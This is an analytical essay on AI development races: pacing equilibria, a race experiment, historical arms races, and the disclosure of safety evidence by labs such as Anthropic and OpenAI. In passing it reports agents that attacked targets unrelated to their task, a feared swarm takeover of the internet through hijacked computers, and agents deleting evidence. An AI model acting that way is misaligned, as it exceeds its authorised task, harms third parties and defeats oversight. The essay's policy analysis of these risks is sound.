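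In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is lower than this, the firms find the extra growth worth the danger and can't sustain pacing. When λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

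Between these limits, which are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms do better when both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Faster progress in safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain. This counts against the worry about safety improvements in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, though the two models treat safety differently. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety improvements make a given version of a technology less dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they raise the level of capability that firms can reach without danger.

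In the middle range, firms can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race if any of them exceeds it. The threat works only if they can see a violation soon enough. When firms hide new models before releasing them, one that cheats can build a lead before its rivals respond. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

The firms can tolerate more delay when racing is more dangerous. With a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers as before, they can keep pacing with a delay of up to 0.09 units of time if λ is 0.6, and up to 0.61 if λ is 0.9. So if the technology is 50% more dangerous, firms can hide their models for about seven times as long. If developers think the danger is small, they need to see each other's work almost at once to keep pacing.

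Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. Anthropic's best internal model is about two months ahead of anything it sells, so a rival that watched only public releases might not notice a sudden speedup in its progress until the next release.

A developer can't easily prove that it has slowed down without also revealing roughly how far it has got. Rivals that are ready to slow down in return need that information, but if they aren't ready and believe that a small lead will decide the race, they may conclude from it that they are close enough to win by cutting corners.

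## What do experiments and past races show?

In the formal models, a developer becomes less careful when it learns that a rival is close, and can become more careful when it learns that a rival is far behind. Real people may not respond this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a small race.

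### A race for two pounds

One experiment recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2. If the players tied, they split the prize.

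The players also earned a little each round. If both chose the safe option, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe option, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

At the end of the race, a winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything they had earned, depending on their group. A winner who had chosen that option half the time faced half that risk, and a loser faced none.

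In a nine-round race, which is the average length, two players who always choose safe earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 units even in the 60% group. If both always choose unsafe, they tie again, with these results:

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always choose unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment, from round 2 |
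|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 7 units | 56% |

Two players in the 90% group who always choose unsafe can expect to lose almost nine-tenths of what they would have earned by being careful. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make players more careful, but people in the 90% group chose unsafe as often as people in the 60% group.

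The 10% group was somewhat less careful, but the comparison is shaky. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This measure of their attitude to risk did not predict who would play unsafe.

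The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, which would raise a 45% chance of choosing unsafe to 66%. In the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, the link is weaker and falls just short of significance.

### Did falling behind matter?

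The claim in the title has less support than the finding about rivals' moves. In a simple model of the data, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly *more* likely to choose unsafe. A fuller model lets the effect of a player's position depend on what both players did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Odds of choosing unsafe when a step behind, compared with being level |
|---|---|
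| Both chose safe | 34% higher |
| Only the rival chose unsafe | 8% higher |
| Only the player chose unsafe | 16% lower |
| Both chose unsafe | 19% lower |

Only the first row clearly fits the title. Its result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the model leaves out what each player did in the first round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they ran this analysis only after their original predictions had failed.

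Falling behind might still affect players' choices more than these figures suggest. A player falls behind by choosing safe more often than the rival, so players who are behind tend to be cautious, and many would keep choosing safe whatever the score. Giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start would separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the player's own caution.

Everyone in the experiment could see the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position. No group played without this information, so the results can't show how a follower reacts to being told it is behind. They do suggest that a rival's behavior may matter more than its position. A developer that hears its rival has dropped its safety tests might drop its own even while ahead, and evidence that the rival is still running them might do more good than a reassuring estimate of the gap.

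Earlier experiments don't settle the matter. Fernández Domingos and Han cite laboratory contests in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took everything. They name only one earlier experiment on a repeated technological race, Daniel Zizzo's study of a patent race with uncertain progress, published in 2002.

A company is also in a very different position from someone playing for £2. In the game, recklessness could hurt only the winner, so a player who was behind risked nothing by gambling unless they won, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, including the loser. Players couldn't talk to each other, raise money or agree to stop, and they had no regulators, customers or worried employees to answer to. The experiment is fair evidence that ordinary people copy a rival's recklessness when little is at stake, but much weaker evidence of what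 a board of directors would do.

### Racing a German bomb

Companies and governments in real races have far more at stake than participants in experiments, but nobody can rerun those races with better-informed racers. The best we can do is compare what the racers believed with what was true.

The United States and Britain started their atomic bomb projects because they feared a German bomb, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* But by the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They kept doing research but never built anything like the Manhattan Project. The Americans tested their bomb in July 1945, so they spent about two and a half years racing a rival that had largely given up on building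 one.

British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that they made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, instead sent investigators into Europe behind the advancing armies. They reached the university at Strasbourg in November 1944 (HistoryNet) and found papers there showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb (Big Think).

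Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had concluded without any captured papers that his fear of a German bomb was ungrounded. In an interview that Underwood (2009) reproduces in *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled reaching this conclusion after he arrived early in 1944 and saw how enormous an effort the bomb required, even from the United States, whose resources the war had left almost untouched.

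Rotblat left before Christmas 1944, but the project did not slow down. It tested the bomb about eight months after the discovery at Strasbourg and ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Japan was not a competitor, and Rotblat says in IEER's *Always the target* that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. But the government still had a war against Japan to finish and a weapon that was nearly ready.

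Some of the project's leaders were also thinking about the next rival. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this four decades later and didn't vouch for the exact words. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Wellerstein also warns that the usual story of Rotblat's departure is too simple.

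Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But nobody could have known that in 1939, when Einstein and others were urging the American government to act. Germany was doing research on uranium, and accurate intelligence would have confirmed it. The news became reassuring only at the end of 1942, when the Manhattan Project already had an army general in charge and factories under construction. Accurate news then might have persuaded more scientists to leave, or allowed more time for precautions, but it probably would not have stopped the work.

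Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the precautions did suffer. They say the physicist Edward Teller privately urged a delay for more calculations on whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany. The team showed that the danger was improbable, but Teller and others stayed worried until after the test. Germany had surrendered before the test, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why it went ahead despite their worries.

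A rival's announcement that it has stopped can be just as hard to believe. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union then expanded its own secret programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists, like Manhattan Project scientists, cited the danger of a rival catching up as a reason to put speed before safety. Anthrax from a Soviet laboratory killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk.

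### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have hundreds by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

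President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found no sign of mass deployment. But he didn't want to reveal the flights, and the planes hadn't covered enough of the country to settle the question. His doubts therefore did little to calm the public argument.

In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles and had been for some time. In June, the American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. By September, with better photographs, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was a handful, and historians usually give it as four.

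Kennedy's government still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. It had sped up the missile programme before the September estimate, Congress expected results, and the Air Force was asking for even more. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, gave another reason in a 1967 speech. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about the forces the Soviets were planning. Satellites could show how many launchers existed in 1961, but missiles take years to build, and the government was trying to match whatever the Soviets might have several years later.

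Better information earlier would probably have reduced the build-up, and the satellites may have kept it from being even larger. An AI developer deciding how much computing power to buy also faces McNamara's problem, because a rival's latest test scores don't show what the rival will train next year.

The correction also affected the follower. Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had, but his boasts worked only while the Americans believed them. In October 1961, an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that they no longer did. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. The news that relieved the leader may have encouraged the follower to gamble, much as a follower with no other way to win does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

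The comparison with AI has limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to build more of an existing weapon from races to develop a new one, and by 1961 the missile race was mostly the first kind. A country can be a few missiles behind without losing such a race, but an AI developer that believes a lead would be decisive may think that being slightly late means losing everything.

### A rumour about a mathematics problem

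On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of mathematical questions. OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it then set a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open. One of these is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite speeds.

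OpenAI also gave its AI agents some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes for fluids without friction, can break down. That persuaded OpenAI to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

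The rumour, which was wrong on an important point, came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had shown that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it learned this only when it contacted them on 6 September, after finishing its own proof and checking it by computer. It had expected to offer them a joint announcement that recognised their priority.

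Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI got more than a rumour from the pair. OpenAI's proof also uses an outside force, an approach that hardly anyone else was taking. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he says he had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and got no answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on them. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, wanted Alpöge's name taken off the paper because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster adds that he hasn't seen how OpenAI's model worked and is not accusing anyone of anything.

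Bubeck calls the allegations false. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it had given every version of the problem, with and without a force, to separate groups of agents. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that there is no proof that OpenAI trained the model on the pair's private work.

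The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence either way. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the basic strategy in earlier work, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites that work. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the strategy without seeing anyone's private drafts.

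Both sides agree that OpenAI began its attempt after hearing about progress elsewhere. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, adding, "We were curious if ours could do it too." *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites the episode as a documented case of a developer responding to a signal of progress. By OpenAI's account, though, it wasn't quite racing to be first, because it thought the others had already succeeded. The rumour was more like the four-minute mile in Ho's comparison, a sign that AI could solve such a problem at all.

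If OpenAI had known exactly what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved, it might not have started that day, but it probably would have started soon. It had been training the new model since 28 August, the model was doing unusually well at mathematics, and the Millennium problems were an obvious way to show what it could do. Once the agents had solved the Euler problem, OpenAI had its own evidence that Navier–Stokes was within reach and no longer needed the rumour. Accurate news that two rivals had solved a closely related problem might even have encouraged OpenAI.

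In their hurry, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their proofs before making them properly readable, which Buckmaster blamed on outside pressure. Nobody had to give up safety tests to win this race.

The work also went so fast that there was very little time to correct a mistake. The Americans had years to learn the truth about German bombs and Soviet missiles. OpenAI found out within a week what its rivals had really done, but by then it had already finished its own work.

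In September, the mathematician Terence Tao warned (quoted in Live Science) that researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas if the mere rumour that somebody is working on a big problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Rivals would then have less reliable information about each other's work and more reason to act on rumours.

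## Can disclosure speed a rival up?

OpenAI started work on the Millennium problems because of a rumour that nobody had meant it to hear. A developer that publishes a warning shares information deliberately, but it can't choose who reads it. The public wants to know how much danger it is in, software maintainers want to know what to fix, and competitors want to know how far the developer has got.

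Anthropic faced this problem on 7 April 2026, when it announced an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. Everyone who read the warning also learned that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws. Ding reports that Sam Altman later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

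Anthropic published summaries of the model's benchmark results with the warning, so competitors had more than the warning to go on, but it shared the details of unpatched flaws only with people who could fix them. Outsiders also looked for clues about how fast Anthropic's research was going. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers whether AI had become as useful to the company as having its technical staff do everything, meetings included, four times as fast. The author thought this very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

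A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving defenders access to its models. Ding points out that we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI had been running the programme since February, and giving defenders more access is different from rushing to build a stronger model.

### A model of warnings and rivals

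Haotian Ding, of Renmin University in Beijing, modeled this problem using a warning that contains no benchmark results or technical instructions. A rival can learn about the sender's progress only from the fact that the sender had a danger to report.

One laboratory tests its AI and may find evidence of a dangerous capability. It can publish that evidence or stay silent, but it can't fake evidence. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning it has a valuable lead that its rival could still close. The rival sees only whether the laboratory publishes a warning, and then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, for example by starting a training run early.

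The laboratory gains a benefit b from publishing, because defenders act on the warning and perhaps because somebody rewards the laboratory. Publishing also has a cost, since the laboratory must check the evidence and remove dangerous details. In each case, this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and one that is not advanced loses K_L. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable.

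Let x be the chance that a warning makes the rival speed up. The laboratory publishes if b is greater than its cost plus the expected loss from the rival's response, so

chance that an advanced laboratory publishes = (b − K_H·x)/C

chance that a less advanced laboratory publishes = (b − K_L·x)/C

Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often, even with identical evidence of danger.

A warning gives the rival a reason to slow down, because a confirmed hazard makes rushing riskier for the rival too, and a reason to speed up, because catching up is more valuable if the laboratory is advanced. Suppose speeding up becomes worthwhile for the rival once the probability that the laboratory is advanced reaches u. Among all laboratories with evidence of a hazard, let q be the share that are advanced. If q is no higher than u, warnings never cause the rival to speed up.

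With q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, C = 5 and a publishing benefit of 2, both kinds of laboratory would publish 40% of the time if the rival never responded to warnings. Advanced laboratories would then issue 60% of the warnings, so the rival would want to speed up. But if it always sped up after a warning, advanced laboratories would stop publishing. All warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, and speeding up in response would not be worthwhile for the rival.

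So the rival speeds up some of the time, just often enough to keep the advanced share of warnings at 50%, where it doesn't mind whether it speeds up or not. Ding shows that the probability is b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

Here b† = 2 + 0.2/0.1 = 4. A warning has a 25% chance of making the rival speed up if the benefit is 1, and a 50% chance if the benefit is 2.

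Suppose 100 laboratories have found a hazard, and 60 of them are advanced. With a benefit of 1, six advanced and six less advanced laboratories publish, and rivals speed up in response to three of the 12 warnings. With a benefit of 2, 12 of each kind publish, and rivals speed up in response to 12 of the 24 warnings. Accelerations have risen fourfold, but a rival that sees a warning still thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is advanced. A regulator that checked only whether the warnings were accurate and what kind of laboratory sent them would not notice that the race had intensified.

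Ding also works out a version in which rivals differ in how easily they can speed up, perhaps because some have spare chips. This replaces the assumption that a rival acts at random, which may seem artificial. Rivals respond to a warning if they can speed up easily and otherwise do not. A higher benefit still produces more warnings and more acceleration, and the rival's belief rises only a little.

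When b is no higher than K_L, as it is when the benefit is 1, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody publishes. Each laboratory stays silent because it expects the rival to treat any warning as proof that the sender is advanced. Ding considers this outcome fragile, because a less advanced laboratory with low costs has the most to gain from publishing, and the rival ought to realise that. Real companies may not reason so carefully, in which case fear of being misread could keep them all silent.

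### Do warnings still reduce the risk?

Warnings can make a rival speed up, but Ding proves that they still lower the overall risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reason to publish is to reduce that risk. Reporting takes resources and may shrink the laboratory's lead, so such a laboratory would publish only if it expected the defenders' fixes to remove more risk than the rival's haste added.

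This requires that nobody rewards the laboratory for publishing, whether with money, good publicity or legal protection. The accident also has to threaten everyone. Otherwise, a laboratory might publish a warning that protects its own customers while the rival's response endangers people the laboratory doesn't care about. The laboratory also has to judge both effects correctly, which is hard when it doesn't know its rival's plans.

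The example can show what rewards do. Count the risk that defenders remove after one public warning as one unit, and suppose that each acceleration adds two units. A less advanced laboratory loses K_L = 1 when its rival speeds up. If that loss comes entirely from the greater danger of an accident, removing half as much danger is worth 0.5. Any benefit above 0.5 must then come from an outside reward:

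| For every 100 laboratories that find a hazard | No reward (b = 0.5) | Reward of 0.5 (b = 1) | Reward of 1.5 (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Times a rival speeds up | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| Net change in risk, in units | −4.5 | −6 | 0 |

A small reward helps because laboratories then publish warnings they would otherwise have withheld. A reward of 1.5 cancels the gain, and a larger one would make the warnings harmful. In Ding's general result, a reward reduces risk only if the laboratory has little to lose from an accident, because a laboratory with a lot to lose already publishes enough warnings.

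Nobody knows where real warnings fall in this table. The Mythos Preview announcement led to patches but also brought Anthropic attention, so Ding's result for unrewarded warnings can't establish that the announcement made people safer. Anthropic's gain doesn't prove that the announcement did harm, either. Whether it did depends on how many flaws defenders fixed and on whether OpenAI or anyone else sped up, which is unknown.

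### When news of a lead discourages rivals

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, learning about it would make the rival less willing to spend money on the race, and a developer might reveal its progress to discourage that spending.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work at every moment, and doubling its effort quadruples its costs. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without revealing its technology, much as Samsung did when it published a video of its folding phone.

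The effect depends on where the other firm stands. When both firms' positions are public, a firm without a breakthrough works less hard if its rival has one, while a firm that already has one works harder if its rival draws level. Under Kocourek's equations, if the firms value future money as much as present money, effort falls by about 30% in the first case and rises by about 76% in the second.

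A firm with a breakthrough therefore never reveals it if it knows its rival has one too. If it doesn't know, its decision depends on how hard the research is. When breakthroughs take a long time, the rival probably hasn't had one and won't soon, so the firm announces its own at once. When they come easily, the firm expects its rival to catch up quickly and stays silent. When the difficulty is in between, each firm wants the other to reveal first, because revealing its position gives its rival an information advantage.

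Ding describes two later papers with similar conclusions. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao and colleagues (2026) study milestones that encourage rivals by showing that a goal is achievable, but also discourage them by showing that the leader is further ahead. Firms publish these milestones when the discouragement is stronger. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort suggests that the encouragement can be stronger when the work takes days.

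Disclosure could speed up some rivals and discourage others. Anthropic and OpenAI are about four weeks apart, so news of a breakthrough at one would probably make the other work harder. A developer seven months behind might give up on the frontier and sell cheaper models instead. But a patent race has a definite end and one prize, while AI developers can keep earning money after losing a round. A follower that fears a decisive lead may also gamble, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, or ask its government for help, whereas the firms in Kocourek's model can only change how hard they work.

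Kocourek also finds that both firms expect higher profits when they can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough than when they must reveal it or can't reveal it. This doesn't show that voluntary disclosure is best for the people the race endangers.

### Sharing the methods themselves

Unlike a warning, published code or training methods change what a rival can do as well as what it believes. In a 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom was mostly favourable about its near-term effects, because sharing methods lets more people use and improve AI. He was more worried about the period just before very advanced AI arrives, when shared methods could leave the leader too little time for safety work.

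The race modelled in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that full precautions take six months, luck plays no part, every team knows the others' positions, and losing to a rival would be as bad as a disaster. A leader that is three months ahead takes half the precautions. If it publishes a method that saves its follower two months, its lead falls to one month and it takes only a sixth.

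Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy was always better, because sharing makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself and lets outsiders work on safety with up-to-date systems. He also thought the answer might depend on whose interests count. People alive today could gain a lot from advanced AI arriving sooner, because some of them would otherwise die before it came. Future generations would lose little from a delay and could lose everything in a disaster, so someone who gives them equal weight should be more willing to slow down.

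Bostrom's clearest recommendation was to share safety techniques, but it is often hard to share them without giving away something else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes a model both safer and more capable, so a rival that learns the technique for safety also gets a better product. Other safety work, such as testing whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons, may expose military secrets. Partners could also hide back doors in software they build together.

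Bucknall and colleagues think that research on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI is safer to do with a rival. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. A leading AI developer could similarly share a way to stop its agents from deleting evidence, for example, but would find it harder to share a whole training process.

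### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The public and rival developers both wanted the evidence behind METR's recent assessment of Anthropic. METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of that evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

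Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could speed up its competitors, is plausible for some of the evidence. A rival that knew where Anthropic's algorithms were improving fastest could move researchers to those areas, and one that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had run into could avoid wasting experiments on them. Anthropic seems to lead OpenAI by about four weeks, so evidence that saved OpenAI two weeks would remove half that lead. The same evidence would matter less to a developer seven months behind, especially if it lacked the chips to use it.

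But even with the redactions, OpenAI can read that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. In Ding's model, this kind of news makes a rival speed up. The redactions mainly prevent rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, and do little to stop rivals who feel behind from racing.

They also prevent outsiders from answering some of the most important questions. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck bears on whether the feedback loop will continue, but outsiders cannot examine the reasons for that finding. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

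Anthropic's case for redaction is probably weakest for the forecasts. A prediction of when AI will do most of the research would help a government prepare, but would help a competitor's engineers much less than a training method. Some forecasts might indirectly reveal a method, and outsiders can't tell how many do. Anthropic had the sole right to decide what to redact, and it benefits commercially from secrecy even when there is no safety reason for it.

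In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), justified the redactions by calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and saying that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that they make METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off" that the company was still assessing.

In September, before METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much evidence as possible. She wrote that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details with a competitor in private is socially and legally difficult. Researchers told her that they read other companies' risk reports to see how those companies train and monitor their models, but that the reports had too little detail to be very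 useful. She therefore argued that publishing more would help rivals become safer. It would also let independent scientists, who gain less from fast progress than company employees do, judge both the risks and the evaluators.

Her first point also supports Anthropic's caution. If rivals learn mainly from public documents, a published report on what speeds up research will reach the people who can use it to go faster. Disclosure should depend on the type of evidence. A company should usually publish how it monitors its AI agents, but not the details of a training method that saves computing power.

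### Public, private or evaluator-only?

A developer can warn defenders without telling its rivals, as Anthropic did with the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found. Ding adds this kind of private channel to the model. A private report reaches fewer defenders than a public one.

Return to the example with a reward of 1.5, and let a private report earn the same reward but remove only 60% as much risk as a public warning. The benefit of reporting privately is then 1.8, compared with 2 for reporting publicly. Advanced laboratories now have an alternative to silence, and they split between the two channels. The chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 50% to 10%. This table also shows what would happen under laws that forced laboratories to report every hazard they found:

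| Rule | Reports per 100 hazards found | Times a rival speeds up | Net change in risk, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Voluntary, private only | 36 | 0 | −22 |
| Voluntary, public or private | 37 | 3 | −28 |
| Compulsory, public | 100 | 100 | +100 |
| Compulsory, private | 100 | 0 | −60 |

Compulsory publication does so badly because laboratories can no longer stay silent. A laboratory that reports a hazard then has a 60% chance of being advanced, which is above the rival's threshold of 50%, so the rival always speeds up. Under voluntary reporting, some advanced laboratories stay silent, so each warning alarms the rival less.

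These figures assume that one acceleration by the rival adds twice as much risk as the fixes after a public warning remove. If it added only half as much as the fixes remove, compulsory publication would reduce risk by 50 units, and by more if the hazard were bad enough to frighten the rival into keeping to its schedule. Laboratories might also respond to a reporting law by running fewer tests, so that they have less to report, and private reports can leak. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the reason for it, which is that a private channel can warn defenders without prompting the rival to hurry.

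But the public can't use a private report to decide how to vote or whether to trust a company, and they can't check whether the recipient acted on it. METR's assessment is a compromise in which an outside expert sees the evidence and publishes a judgement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement on the grounds that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It adds that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

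Independence also depends on who controls access. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic planned a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but dropped it before METR had reached any conclusion. It also reports that METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its own findings depended on that evidence. Without this right, readers might have assumed that the published figures were all the evidence.

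A legislature could see the evidence without publishing it. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the British committee, replied to White on the same day and asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this didn't justify withholding them from a committee whose job is to examine the risks. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, wants the US Congress to see the full version and supports using a subpoena to get it.

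Byrne's request is hard to refuse on Anthropic's stated grounds, because a confidential copy would not speed up competitors unless it leaked. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few committee members or advisers read the report in a supervised room. The committee would probably need technical help to understand it, but unlike METR, it does not need Anthropic's goodwill to continue its work.

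Ding recommends combining the channels. Developers would issue public warnings voluntarily, but they would have to give their test records to an oversight body or outside evaluator, which would keep them confidential. That body or evaluator could then check whether developers' announcements left out anything they had found. If rivals catch up within about seven months, most of what Anthropic redacted in November 2026 will be of little use to them by the following summer, and Anthropic could publish it then. Delayed publication would come too late for anyone who needed to act on the evidence in the meantime, so it could supplement confidential access but not replace it.

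## What have developers disclosed, and could it slow the race?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which AI companies rarely share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thinks they were still worth publishing because developers urgently need shared safety measures, and he hopes the figures will help developers slow down together. Anthropic published its own figures twelve days later.

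### Three months of disclosures

The exchange grew out of Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how to control stronger ones. By the autumn of 2026, he had two reasons to want slower progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of work on making AI do what its developers intend could greatly reduce the danger.

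He proposed three steps. First, every leading developer would host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Developers would keep training models throughout but spend longer making each one safe.

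Within days, Anthropic published figures for the share of its research that AI leads, the oversight of its AI agents and the use of its computing power. The share led by AI was 26%, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Claude was already writing over 80% of the company's code in May, so "leading" evidently means more than writing code. Another developer's figure would be comparable only if that developer defined "leading" in the same way. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing, so they could also help outsiders see whether a promise to slow down had any effect.

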